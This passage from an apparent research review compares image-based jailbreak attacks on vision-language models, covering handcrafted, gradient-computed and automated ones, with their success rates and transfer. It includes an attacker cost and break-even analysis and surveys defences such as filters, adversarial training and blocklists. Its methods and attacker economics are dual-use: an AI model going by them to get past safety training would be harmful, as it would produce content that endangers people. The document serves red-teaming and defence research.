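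*Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a controlled study of image jailbreaks, excludes gradient-based attacks because they need more access than a single exchange with a black-box model. It treats them as "upper-bound references". That label is reasonable for an image computed on the victim model, but not for one that has to transfer from another model. In Cui and colleagues' test, FigStep beat transferred UMK images on every model.

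Jia and colleagues' results show that FigStep understates how well handcrafted attacks can work on commercial models. MML, which encodes the request and has the model decode it, succeeded on 56.6% of requests on GPT-4o, compared with 9.7% for FigStep. On Gemini 2.5 Flash the rates were 50.7% and 15.8%, and on GPT-5 they were 15.3% and 4.2%. CS-DJ, which splits a request into smaller questions and shows them in a busy collage, also succeeded more often than FigStep on all three models. FigStep did better than both on some open models, including GLM-4.1V.

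FigStep was the only handcrafted attack Zhang and colleagues tried on the commercial models, and a newer one might have matched their computed images. Their images succeeded 2.4 times as often as FigStep on Gemini 3.1 Pro, while MML succeeded 3.2 times as often as FigStep on the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models, requests and judges differed, so these ratios don't show which attack is stronger.

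### Why the same attack gets such different scores

The same attack on the same model can get very different scores in different studies. The table gives four examples, with success rates in percent. The MiniGPT4 version here uses Vicuna-13B, an open language model with weaker safety training than Llama 2.

| Attack and model | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|
| FigStep on MiniGPT4 | 85.2 (Gong and colleagues) | 22.0 (Weng and colleagues, GPT-4 as judge) |
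| FigStep on GLM-4.1V | 88.3 (Cui and colleagues) | 51.3 (Jia and colleagues) |
| FigStep on Kimi-VL | 73.0 (Cui and colleagues) | 39.9 (Jia and colleagues) |
| Niu and colleagues' image on MiniGPT4 | 65.5 (Weng and colleagues, GPT-4 as judge) | 15.4 (Jia and colleagues) |

These gaps of 33 to 63 points are larger than most of the differences between the two families. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that researchers often judge which attack is stronger by comparing success rates that measure different things. Comparisons within a single study avoid much of this problem, but the researchers' choices can still favour one family.

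*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviews 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. It reports that researchers often take their definition of success from an earlier dataset or judge without stating it. It also ran eight judges on the same answers. Changing the judge, or the score it required for a success, could change the success rate. In one comparison, it also changed which model looked more robust. Weng and colleagues' results show that changing the judge can also reverse which attack looks stronger.

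The choice of judge affects how to read the comparison between FigStep and UltraBreak. Cui and colleagues used a HarmBench classifier, and in Weng and colleagues' tests a HarmBench classifier rated FigStep much lower than GPT-4 did. A judge that checked only for unsafe content might have put FigStep clearly ahead, but it would not necessarily have been a better judge, because some of the extra successes might have been descriptions of the picture.

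Gong and colleagues found a large effect with both human and automatic judges, so the choice of judge mattered less in their tests. FigStep raised the success rate on MiniGPT4 with Llama 2 by 72 points according to people and 60 points according to an automatic judge. On LLaVA-1.5, the gains were 60 and 54 points.

Jia and colleagues' stricter judge rated each answer from 1 to 5 for specificity, and an attack needed at least a 3 to succeed. The answers to all five gradient-based attacks on MiniGPT4 averaged less than 3, which they give as the main reason for the low success rates. They note that the model may have withheld detail or may have been unable to provide more. A weak model can therefore make an attack look less effective even when the attack gets past its refusals.

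Gong and colleagues counted a request as a success if any of five attempts worked, which can raise a score a great deal. Zhang and colleagues didn't use this rule. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rule would raise FigStep's 17.25% on GPT-5.6 to about 61% and Jailbreak Connectivity's 41.94% to about 93%. Real gains are usually smaller because some requests are harder than others and fail repeatedly. On MiniGPT4 with Llama 2, FigStep's success rate rose from about 60% with one attempt to 90% with five, while independent attempts would have raised it to 99%.

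Rewording the typed message between attempts helps even more. In the 150-question comparison, Gong and colleagues tried FigStep with ten extra versions of the message, and its success rate rose from 82% to 100% on illegal activities, from 38% to 76% on hate speech and from 86% to 98% on malware. A simpler attack that prints only the harmful phrase also improved with rewording, from 18% to 42% on hate speech. That is slightly higher than FigStep's 38% without rewording, so a fair comparison has to give both attacks the same number of tries.

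Success also depends on the victim model's temperature, a setting that makes its wording more varied when raised. On the 50-question sample, FigStep's success rate on MiniGPT4 rose from 58% at the lowest temperature to 90% at the highest. The five-attempt rule probably contributed to this rise, since repeating a question helps only if the answers vary.

Some of the legal, financial and health questions in these collections of requests are hardly harmful, such as a SafeBench question about whether a headache is a sign of a brain tumour. Cui and colleagues left out these three topics because they could produce misleadingly high success rates. Gong and colleagues kept them in their main results but left them out of the 150-question comparison with other attacks.

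Zhang and colleagues also included the three advice categories, but leaving them out would shrink the lead of their attack, Jailbreak Connectivity, over FigStep by less than one percentage point on either GPT-5.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without those categories, the averages would be 40.4% for Jailbreak Connectivity and 16.4% for FigStep on GPT-5.6, and 46.8% and 19.7% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These averages are newly calculated from the published rates for each category. Both attacks did much worse on requests about illegal activity, where Jailbreak Connectivity succeeded 20.6% of the time on GPT-5.6 and FigStep 4.5%.

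## Do templates and automation remove the cost of a new image for each request?

Templates and automation make each new image much less work, but the attacker still has to make one for every request. A template fixes the scene and layout, and software can write, draw and test the rest. Computing one image for all requests therefore saves work only if the attacker has many requests and the image succeeds on the target model.

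### One character for every question

Visual-RolePlay comes closest to a universal handcrafted image. In its basic version, a language model invents a new villain for each question. Ma and colleagues then looked for one villain that would work for all 2,000 questions in RedTeam-2K. They used 1,200 questions for training, 400 for validation and 400 for testing. A language model proposed ten characters, then five more in each of four rounds, using the most successful earlier ones as examples.

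The table shows success rates, in percent, on the 400 test questions. The researchers chose the fixed character on LLaVA-1.6, so the other three rows also show how well it transfers.

| Model | Typed question with a blank image | FigStep | New character for each question | One character for all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 7.75 | 15.00 | 38.00 | 45.00 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 5.00 | 20.50 | 29.50 | 33.00 |
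| OmniLMM | 19.00 | 22.25 | 28.50 | 24.50 |
| InternVL 1.5 | 8.25 | 22.00 | 28.25 | 28.25 |
| **Average** | 10.00 | 19.94 | 31.06 | 32.69 |

Reusing one character worked at least as well on average as tailoring one to each request. Its small lead means little, because Ma and colleagues report 28.50% for tailored characters on OmniLMM in one experiment and 31.25% in another. The fixed character may have done so well because it was the best of about 30 candidates, whereas the language model made only one attempt at each tailored character. When the researchers chose the character on Qwen-VL-Chat instead, the average was 29.4%.

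Ma and colleagues conclude that a single image can make a model give many harmful responses, but only the character stayed the same across questions. They printed each question below the portrait, so 400 questions required 400 different pictures. An attacker could try typing the question and leaving the picture unchanged, but Ma and colleagues report no test of this.

The template still removes nearly all the work of making a new picture. The attacker no longer needs a language model to invent a character or an image generator to draw it, and only has to print one line of text. But the attacker first has to find a good character. The researchers' settings imply scoring 30 candidates on 256 training questions each, which takes about 7,700 queries before validation begins.

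The portrait mattered on only some models. Ma and colleagues also tried describing the tailored characters in typed text and attaching a blank image. This worked about as well as the pictures on OmniLMM and InternVL 1.5, with success rates of 28.25% and 27.50%, but less well on LLaVA-1.6 (24.75%) and Qwen-VL-Chat (2.50%).

### What software makes again for each request

Other researchers have automated making new images instead of keeping part of the picture the same. In *IDEATOR* (ICCV 2025), Wang, Li and colleagues had one VLM attack another. The attacking model writes a message and describes a picture, which an image generator draws. It then reads the other model's answer and revises the message and the picture. It can try seven lines of attack for three rounds each, or at most 21 attempts per request.

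Best-of-N sampling doesn't need an attacking model. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) printed each request in an image and randomly varied the lettering and background until the target model gave a harmful answer or they had tried 7,200 images.

Two more recent systems combine tricks from earlier attacks. *PolyJailbreak* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a score after each attempt, to choose ways of disguising the text and the picture. *A Multimodal Automatic Redteaming Evaluation based on Atomic Jailbreak Strategy Decoupling* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes HACA, a system developed at the Chinese company ByteDance. In HACA, a language model chooses from 30 techniques, then other models write a new message and draw a new picture.

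*GAMBIT* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines a template with automation. It starts with a picture for each request, shuffles pieces of it and presents the task as a competitive game, which stays the same for every request. If the victim model refuses, a language model rewrites other parts of the message.

The table shows how many messages each system sends to the victim for one request, and one of its main results.

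| System | What changes for each request | Attempts per request | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDEATOR | message and picture | 5.34 on average, at most 21 | 94% on MiniGPT4 |
| Best-of-N | lettering and background | at most 7,200 | 56% on GPT-4o |
| PolyJailbreak | message and picture | at most 15 | 97.5% on GPT-4o |
| GAMBIT | picture, and message after a refusal | at most 5 | 85.9% on GPT-4o |
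| HACA | message and picture | 1.90 on average, at most 10 | 97.7% on GPT-5 |

We can't rank the systems by these rates, because the researchers used different requests and judges. Counting attempts also understates the work involved. All five systems need someone or something to judge whether an answer is harmful, and all except Best-of-N use other AI models to write messages or draw pictures.

IDEATOR, which makes new images, and UMK, which reuses one computed image and one string of text, both succeeded on 94% of the same 100 AdvBench requests to MiniGPT4, compared with 35% for asking directly. UMK needed the model's weights to compute its image and text. IDEATOR needed only black-box access, but it made a new picture and message on each attempt, or roughly 530 attempts for the 100 requests.

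Automation saves the attacker from designing each image, but much of the newer systems' strength comes from designs that people had already published. Zhao and colleagues took their 30 techniques from earlier research. When they chose techniques at random, they succeeded against GPT-5 on 94% of 50 requests about illegal activities, with an average of 3.24 attempts. Letting a language model choose raised success to 100% and reduced the average to 1.90. Random choices from PolyJailbreak's library also did well.

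In Hu and colleagues' tests of GAMBIT on GPT-4o, a fixed template was enough for most self-harm requests, but requests about harm to animals depended much more on automatic rewriting after refusals. No request in either category succeeded without an attack. Shuffling the pictures and adding the fixed game succeeded on 69.3% of the self-harm requests and 37.3% of the animal requests. Rewriting the message after refusals raised these rates to 88.0% and 64.7%.

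Extra attempts bring smaller gains as the success rate rises. Hughes and colleagues found that Best-of-N roughly follows a power law:

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

Here N is the maximum number of attempts per request, and a and b are constants that depend on the model. If 100 attempts give a success rate of 25% and b is 0.3, then 1,000 attempts would give about 50%, and 10,000 about 71%. Using only the first 1,000 attempts, the researchers predicted the success rate for 7,200 images with an average error of 6.3 percentage points.

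Even after many attempts, attacks on some models failed for most requests. Best-of-N images succeeded on 33% of requests against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, PolyJailbreak on 34.5% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and GAMBIT on 31.3% against OpenAI's o4-mini.

### Using finished images on other models

An automated search takes less effort per model if its results also work on other models. Wang and colleagues tested this by sending three other models the unchanged pictures and messages that IDEATOR had made for MiniGPT4. The table compares the success rates, in percent, with those of MM-SafetyBench's images.

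| Victim model | No attack | MM-SafetyBench images | IDEATOR pictures and messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with Llama 2 | 7 | 46 | 82 |
| InstructBLIP | 12 | 29 | 88 |
| Chameleon | 16 | 22 | 75 |

An attacker could therefore reuse what IDEATOR's search produced, as long as the requests stayed the same. The Chameleon result is especially informative because Chameleon processes images differently from the other two models. IDEATOR's pictures contain recognisable scenes, which may help them transfer, but the messages changed too, so the experiment doesn't show how much the pictures contributed.

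The same researchers later produced a fixed collection of 3,654 pictures with messages, using Google's Gemini with its safety settings turned off as the attacking model. They then tried it on 11 newer models. Its harder part succeeded 46.3% of the time on GPT-4o and 19.7% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Such a collection can be tried on other models without making new images.

PolyJailbreak's designers also tested whether inputs made for one model worked on others. They report strong transfer for the inputs made for Llama 3.2 Vision and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two of the models that were hardest for it to jailbreak. The inputs made for Claude often transferred better than those made for Llama, although PolyJailbreak had succeeded less often on Claude than on Llama.

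Successful Best-of-N prompts are much less dependable. When Hughes and colleagues sent them again, they got harmful answers only about 20% of the time. Many had worked only because repeated attempts eventually produced an unlikely answer, so they are poor candidates for reuse, even on the same model.

GAMBIT and HACA ran their searches directly on each victim model. Their results show that the methods work on many models, but not that an image made for one model works on another. An attacker may have to run a new search for each model, although this would take only about two attempts per request if HACA's average holds elsewhere.

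### Text often works better than a fixed picture

A template that takes little effort to use is of little use if the model refuses the result. *PolyJailbreak* compared several handcrafted image attacks with text-only attacks on 400 requests. The table shows their success rates, in percent, on four commercial models from 2024 and 2025.

| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
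|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 4.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| FigStep | 3.00 | 2.25 | 5.25 | 0.00 |
| MM-SafetyBench images | 18.75 | 7.50 | 10.00 | 0.50 |
| HADES | 14.25 | 3.75 | 9.00 | 0.00 |
| DarkCite (text only) | 68.00 | 75.50 | 58.75 | 29.75 |
| FlipAttack (text only) | 90.75 | 90.50 | 96.50 | 46.00 |
| PolyJailbreak | 97.50 | 86.00 | 97.25 | 34.50 |

FigStep did little better than asking directly on any of these models. The other two image designs helped somewhat on GPT-4o and Gemini but hardly at all on Claude. Wang and colleagues tested five text-only attacks and five existing image attacks, and on each of the four models the weakest text attack did better than the strongest image attack, though by only one request on Claude. FlipAttack, which disguises the request by rearranging its text, even beat PolyJailbreak on GPT-4.1 and Claude.

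The ranking was different on some older open models. On LLaVA-1.5, for example, FigStep succeeded on 76.3% of requests and FlipAttack on 13.3%. Wang and colleagues explain that small models often misunderstand FlipAttack's long, disguised messages, which large models can decode. They suggest that image attacks have become weaker because developers have improved safety training on images and because many image attacks neglect the wording of the typed message.

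*PolyJailbreak* reports a success rate of 14.8% for a version of the image attack MML on GPT-4o, whereas Jia and colleagues found 56.6% for MML on the same model. The two teams used different requests and judges, and may have used different versions of the attack. The strongest image designs may therefore work better than the comparison in *PolyJailbreak* suggests.

Other researchers have also found text more effective than images. With up to 7,200 attempts per request, Best-of-N succeeded on 87% of requests to GPT-4o using text and 56% using images. With at most 100 attempts per request, the text version still succeeded on 50% and cost $9 to run.

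Zhao and colleagues tested text and picture changes separately and together on GPT-5, using the 50 requests about illegal activities. Rewriting only the text succeeded on 94% of requests and took 2.42 attempts on average. Changing only the picture succeeded on 24% and took 8.70 attempts. Changing both succeeded on every request and took 1.90 attempts. Compared with rewriting the text alone, adding new pictures therefore gained three successful requests and saved about half an attempt per request.

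In the test of pictures alone, the attacker still typed the harmful request in full, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the low success rate to an outer filter that could easily detect that text. A picture may help more when the text doesn't state the harmful aim openly. PolyJailbreak's results on Gemini 2.5 Flash support this. New text alone succeeded on 25.5% of requests and new pictures alone on 25.0%, but the two together succeeded on 97.3%.

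How much a new picture helps depends on the model. An attacker using PolyJailbreak on Gemini 2.5 Flash would lose most of their successes without one, while an attacker using HACA on GPT-5 could skip making one and lose almost none.

### How many requests repay the cost of a computed image?

A simple model shows when one reusable image costs less than many new ones. Let F be the fixed cost of preparing an attack, c the cost of making the image for each request, n the number of requests and p the success rate. The attacker expects np successes, so the average cost of a success is:

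(F + nc) / (np)

A universal computed image has a high fixed effort F and a per-request effort c close to zero. A handcrafted attack with a ready-made template has a low F, but the attacker must spend c on every request. If both succeed equally often, the computed image takes less total effort once the number of requests n exceeds the computed image's F divided by the handcrafted attack's c.

UltraBreak gives a realistic value for F of about 9,800 seconds, or 2.7 hours. Cui and colleagues computed its image in 1,300 steps, each taking 7.55 seconds on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip.

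The next table compares those 2.7 hours with the time several methods take to make a new image for each request. The ten minutes for handwork and the five seconds for each automated attempt are assumptions. The table also assumes equal success rates and treats an hour of human work as equal to an hour on the chip.

| How the attacker makes each image | Time per request | Requests needed to break even |
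|---|---|---|
| By hand | 10 minutes | about 16 |
| By machine, with IDEATOR's average of 5.34 attempts | 27 seconds | about 370 |
| By machine, with HACA's average of 1.90 attempts | 9.5 seconds | about 1,030 |
| By machine, with one attempt | 5 seconds | about 2,000 |

Automation therefore raises the break-even point from about 16 requests to hundreds or thousands. A plain FigStep image is even faster to make. Gong and colleagues measured about one second per request, which would put the break-even point at about 9,200 requests. Someone who wants help with a single crime is unlikely to have that many requests, but a researcher testing a model might, since IDEATOR's collection alone contains 3,654 pictures with messages.

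Human time and chip time also have different prices. At illustrative rates of $30 for an hour of human work and $3 for an hour on an H100, computing the UltraBreak image would cost about $8 and making an image by hand in ten minutes would cost $5, so the computed image would be cheaper from the second request on. The difference in price matters much less when a machine also makes the new images, especially if it uses a similar chip.

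The 2.7 hours covers only the final computation, not failed runs, experiments with different settings or the work of designing the method. Templates and automated systems require similar work that is easy to overlook. PolyJailbreak, for example, begins by gathering information about how the victim model refuses requests, and people check the findings by hand. An attacker who uses published code avoids much of the design work for either kind of attack.

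The break-even point also depends on the number of models. If a computed image works only on its own surrogate, an attacker targeting three open models must compute three images. This triples the fixed work and raises the break-even point against handmade images from about 16 to 49 requests, assuming each handmade image works on all three models.

An automated attack can still take a lot of computation per request. If each Best-of-N attempt took five seconds, a request that used all 7,200 attempts would take ten hours, more than three times as long as computing the UltraBreak image. The attacker could finish sooner by running the attempts in parallel, but would still have to run all of them.

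### A low success rate can outweigh the saving

The calculations so far assume that both attacks succeed equally often. If the handcrafted attack has success rate pₕ and the computed image has success rate pᵤ, the break-even point becomes:

n = (F / c) × (pₕ / pᵤ)

If the computed image succeeds half as often, the attacker needs twice as many requests to recover the time spent computing it. If it succeeds a tenth as often, the break-even point rises from about 16 to 164 requests compared with handmade images, and from about 2,000 to almost 20,000 compared with images that take five seconds to make.

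A fair comparison also subtracts the success rate of asking directly, without an attack. UltraBreak's success rate on GPT-5 was only two percentage points higher than that, so for 100 requests the attacker would use 2.7 hours of computing to get about two more answers.

HACA gained far more on GPT-5, where it succeeded on 97.7% of requests, compared with 7.7% for asking directly. At five seconds per attempt, 100 requests would take about 16 minutes and gain about 90 answers. Each extra answer would take about 11 seconds, compared with 82 minutes for UltraBreak. UltraBreak would need about 46,000 requests to match HACA's time per extra answer. The two studies used different requests and judges, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is too large for small changes in the assumed times to close.

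On Claude Sonnet 4.5, UltraBreak succeeded less often than asking directly, so the 2.7 hours spent making its image would not be worthwhile however many requests reused it.

The average effort per success also leaves out which requests succeed. An image that works on 2% of requests could take very little effort per success if the attacker tried it on enough of them, but the other 98% would still go unanswered. An attacker who needs an answer to a particular request would usually do better to make a new image or rewrite the text.

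## Which defences stop each kind of attack?

Checking the model's answer and training the model to refuse can work against both handcrafted and gradient-based attacks. Altering the image mainly disrupts gradient-based attacks, and searching it for harmful text helps only if the attacker put words there. If one image works for many requests, defenders can block that single file, but the attacker can compute another.

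### Altering the image before the model sees it

A defender can add noise to an image, rotate it, compress it or smooth it. A gradient-based image depends on precise pixel values, so these changes should weaken the attack. A FigStep image should keep working as long as its words stay legible.

Gong and colleagues added heavy random noise to FigStep images for 50 questions. The attack's success rate fell from 90% to 86% on MiniGPT4 with Llama 2 and from 82% to 76% on CogVLM, and stayed at 92% on LLaVA-1.5. Across the three models, the noise stopped five attacks out of 150. It also made the models worse at 30 ordinary questions about images, with five fewer correct answers out of 90.

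Computed images are more fragile. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) tests images that plant an attacker's instruction in a model's input. This aim differs from a jailbreak's, but the images depend on exact pixels in the same way. In one test on the model used to compute them, they succeeded 57.8% of the time against a defence that relies on partial views of the picture, 10.8% after random rotation, 7.8% after JPEG compression and never after smoothing.

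JailGuard uses this fragility to detect attacks. It makes several altered copies of an input, compares the model's answers, and treats large differences as evidence of an attack. Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested it on Qwen2.5-VL in *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models via Causal Discovery*. JailGuard cut the attack success rate from 75.1% to 14.5% for computed images, but only from 36.3% to 20.8% for MM-SafetyBench's handcrafted images.

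Weng and colleagues found no such difference. On average across six models, JailGuard detected 62% of FigStep inputs and 62% of Niu and colleagues' computed images. This is weaker evidence about computed images, because four of the six models were not used to compute them, and on average the images were little more effective than a blank picture.

CIDER, another detector, removes noise from the image and measures how much this changes the image's similarity to the typed request. In Weng and colleagues' tests, it cut the average success rate of Niu and colleagues' images from 42.1% to 2.7%. Typed requests with no image succeeded 22.6% of the time, so CIDER must also have blocked many requests that would have succeeded without an image. Jia and colleagues later found that CIDER can also detect some handcrafted images. In their tests on GPT-4o, it cut the success rate of the collage attack CS-DJ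 from 23.0% to 3.2%, but barely affected FigStep, which went from 9.7% to 9.2%.

Two detectors, CIDER and JailGuard, made the models much less useful. Weng and colleagues tested the models on MM-Vet, which scores ordinary image tasks from 0 to 1. The average score fell from 0.30 to 0.19 with CIDER and to 0.18 with JailGuard, probably because the detectors mistook many harmless inputs for attacks.

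### Reading the request

FigStep keeps the harmful request out of the typed message, so a filter that checks only typed text will miss it. A defender can extract the words from the picture with text-recognition software and check them too. Gong and colleagues found that the software recognised the text in 89% of cases. However, Llama 2 flagged only 40% of the extracted text as harmful, and OpenAI's moderation tool only 30%, so the main weakness was in classifying the text. Some of the missed cases may have been nearly harmless questions about law, money or health.

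Gong and colleagues cite OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) for the text filter around GPT-4V. They argue that such external tools offer only temporary protection as long as the model itself fails to connect the meaning of an image with its safety training.

A simpler defence is to tell the model to check the image itself. Gong and colleagues added a standing instruction to look for text in the image and refuse if that text was harmful. FigStep's success rate fell from 90% to 80% on MiniGPT4 and from 82% to 64% on CogVLM, but did not change on LLaVA-1.5.

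AdaShield, a later defence of this kind, did much better. In Weng and colleagues' tests, it cut FigStep's average success rate from 25.1% to 3.1% with a fixed instruction and to 0.9% with an instruction refined by a language model. The refined version halved LLaVA-1.5's score on ordinary tasks, but four of the other five models scored higher with it. AdaShield was less effective against disguised requests. In Jia and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o, it cut FigStep's success rate from 9.7% to 1.3%, but that of MML, which encodes the request, only from 56.6% to 37.9%.

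Searching the image for words will not help against an abstract computed pattern. But an attacker who uses one image for every request has to state each request elsewhere, usually by typing it in full, and an ordinary text filter can catch it there without examining the image. Zhao and colleagues suspected that such a filter was why changing only the image rarely worked on GPT-5.

Some defences turn the image into text so that the model's safety training on text applies to it. Chen and colleagues describe one called ECSO ("Eyes Closed, Safety On"). Jia and colleagues found that on GPT-4o, ECSO cut MML's success rate from 56.6% to 27.5% but lowered FigStep's by little more than one percentage point.

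Such a defence may lower the success rate without analysing what the picture shows. *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (2026) reports tests of encoded requests on five frontier VLMs. ECSO had almost no effect when the request came as text alone, but cut the success rate by up to 73 percentage points when the researchers attached an unrelated picture. A blank picture also produced the effect. The researchers suggest that the defence runs its checks only when an image is present.

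### Checking the answer

A checker screens the model's answer before the user sees it and blocks or rewrites anything harmful. This defence applies whether the attacker printed the request in the image or computed a pattern, because the harmful content ends up in the answer either way. Its success depends on how well the checker recognises harmful answers.

Jia and colleagues tested three checkers against four handcrafted attacks on GPT-4o. The table shows success rates in percent. The HIMRD attack divides the harmful meaning between the picture and the text.

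| Attack | No defence | MLLM-Protector | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 9.7 | 4.6 | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| CS-DJ | 23.0 | 14.9 | 18.4 | 21.1 |
| HIMRD | 12.9 | 3.7 | 7.6 | 7.2 |
| MML | 56.6 | 0.3 | 19.9 | 56.3 |

MLLM-Protector stopped nearly all of the MML attacks, while ShieldLM stopped almost none. Jia and colleagues don't report how many harmless answers each checker blocked, so a checker that blocks too much would look very good in this table. They tested the 15 defences in their benchmark only against handcrafted attacks. The claim that checkers work equally well against computed images is therefore an inference from how they operate.

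Developers also judge their models by the answers. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists vision and disallowed content as separate parts of its safety tests. The disallowed-content tests use difficult conversations modelled on real use and mainly measure whether the model avoids an unsafe answer. OpenAI reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real use and from human red-teamers. A better overall score on tests like these doesn't show whether a model has become more resistant to printed requests, computed images or both.

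High scores on standard tests can also hide weaknesses. In XSafeAI's *A Safety Report*, which compares recent models, GPT-5.2 scored highest on the vision-language benchmark, at about 92%. In a separate test with text jailbreaks, its worst-case safety score was 82%, and no model scored above 85%.

### Training the model itself

Developers can fine-tune a VLM on VLGuard, a collection of harmful pictures and questions paired with safe replies. In Weng and colleagues' tests, this training stopped every attack of both kinds on LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6. It protected Qwen-VL less, reducing FigStep's success rate only from 42% to 33%. The training barely changed the average score on ordinary tasks across the four models they trained.

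Yin, Cao and colleagues (2025) got a very different result for computed images in *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks*. They computed new images on the LLaVA models after VLGuard training, whereas Weng and colleagues had used images computed on other models. The table shows average success rates, in percent, on two sizes of LLaVA.

| Attack | No defence | VLGuard | SafeMLLM |
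|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 43.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| MM-SafetyBench images | 25.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qi and colleagues' method | 48.8 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
| Niu and colleagues' method | 67.0 | 62.0 | 3.0 |

VLGuard stopped nearly all the handcrafted attacks but hardly affected new images made with Niu and colleagues' method. On the smaller LLaVA model, the new images' success rate even rose from 75% to 88%. A defence that stops an existing image may therefore fail once an attacker with the model's weights computes a new one.

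SafeMLLM, Yin, Cao and colleagues' own defence, uses adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly attack a model and train it to resist. Each round has two steps. First, a program searches for vectors that make the model agree to a batch of harmful requests. It places some before the typed request, where an image would go, and some after it, where an attacker might add text. Working with vectors directly is faster than computing a real image and a text string. The program then keeps the vectors fixed and adjusts the model's connector and language model to reduce a loss that, in simplified form, is:

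L = −Σᵢ log p(rᵢ | qᵢ, P) − Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | uⱼ, xⱼ)

Here rᵢ is a refusal of harmful request qᵢ, P is the set of attacking vectors, and yⱼ is a good answer to an ordinary question uⱼ about image xⱼ. The first sum reverses the attacker's objective by making a refusal likely despite the attack. The second keeps the model useful. The full method also rewards the model for favouring the refusal over a compliant answer.

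Across six models, SafeMLLM cut the average success rate of Niu and colleagues' method from 64.0% to 1.5%, and that of Qi and colleagues' method from 35.8% to 0.4%. It also stopped all FigStep attacks, which had succeeded 35.0% of the time, even though SafeMLLM's own attack step works with vectors instead of printed requests. The better of two methods that adversarially train only the language model left success rates of 19.8% for Niu and colleagues' images and 18.7% for FigStep.

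A model that refuses everything would also score near zero in these tests, so the ordinary questions in the training matter. When the researchers left them out, a language model's rating of InstructBLIP's ordinary answers fell from 7.3 to 2.0 out of 10, because InstructBLIP refused so often. Yin, Cao and colleagues report that training with these questions included had little effect on normal use. The results are promising for both kinds of attack, but they were reported by the defence's own designers and cover only early open models and attacks from 2023 and 2024.

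### Stopping harmful answers inside the model

Circuit Breakers, a defence first developed for language models, changes the internal representations that lead to harmful answers. Rando and colleagues applied it to Chameleon-7B using only text attacks and then tested whether it also protected against computed images. The table shows success rates, in percent, on 80 requests.

| Attack | Without Circuit Breakers | With Circuit Breakers |
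|---|---|---|
| Separate images, direct shortcut | 70.0 | 3.8 |
| Separate images, vocabulary-mixture shortcut | 71.3 | 0.0 |
| One image trained on 20 requests, direct shortcut | 72.5 | 10.0 |
| One image trained on 20 requests, vocabulary-mixture shortcut | 51.3 | 1.3 |
| Separate text strings (GCG) | 63.8 | 10.0 |

The protection carried over from text to images. The researchers computed a separate image for each request on the defended model, which was a harder test than reusing old images. The result fits the idea that text and image attacks lead to harmful answers through some of the same internal activity, at least in a fusion model such as Chameleon.

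More frequent refusals were only part of the defence's effect. With the best single image, the defended model refused 54% of requests, gave harmful answers to 10%, and did neither for the other 36%. Rando and colleagues say that Circuit Breakers often made the model produce gibberish, and they don't report how well it handled harmless requests.

CARE, Fu and colleagues' defence, changes a model's internal activity while it runs, without retraining it. It compares activity on harmful and harmless inputs, finds the patterns that vary most strongly on the harmful ones and removes them. On Qwen2.5-VL, CARE cut the attack success rate from 36.3% to 8.7% for MM-SafetyBench's images and from 73.2% to 10.7% for one set of computed images. Correcting the activity for both pictures and words worked better than correcting either alone. The rates were 26.7% and 30.2% without the correction for pictures,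 and 17.5% and 27.5% without the correction for words. CARE also lowered the model's MM-Vet score by about 6%.

The best correction may differ from one model to another. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Bodin and colleagues, 2026) compared several such methods on four model families and found that none was best at both restoring refusals and preserving usefulness. On Qwen2.5-VL, an instruction to ignore the image gave the best balance of the two.

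### Can defenders block one image?

A service could keep a list of known attack images and reject any upload that matches one. This would work well against a universal image such as Cui and colleagues' UltraBreak, since blocking one file would stop its use for every request. A list of old FigStep pictures would miss new ones, because FigStep makes a different picture for each request.

FigStep repeats its layout and typed message, but blocking those could affect ordinary users who want help completing a list. An abstract attack pattern has no such everyday use, so blocking it would do very little harm. A service might also find an attack image that isn't yet on its list by noticing that the same strange picture keeps arriving with different harmful requests.

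The main objection to blocking known images is that many different images can jailbreak a model. Rando and colleagues computed four images, using two shortcuts and either 10 or 20 training requests, and each succeeded on more than half of 80 new requests to the undefended Chameleon. The curve in Zhang and colleagues' attack provides more working images. UltraBreak's image took about 2.7 hours to compute, so replacing a blocked image need not take long for someone who already has the method and a suitable surrogate model.

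These images are also hard to recognise by a general property. One common defence against computed text measures perplexity, or how surprising the input is to the model, because strings such as GCG's tend to look like nonsense. Rando and colleagues found that their attack images had lower perplexity than ordinary images, so a perplexity filter would not catch them.

A blocklist also works only where someone controls what reaches the model. Universal images have worked best on open models, which attackers can run themselves without the blocklist. A commercial service can enforce one, but it would gain little on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, where UltraBreak gave attackers no clear advantage. A blocklist would be more useful for the smaller commercial models, on which UltraBreak had some success. Jia and colleagues' benchmark does not include a blocklist among its 15 defences, so it cannot show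 how much protection one would give.
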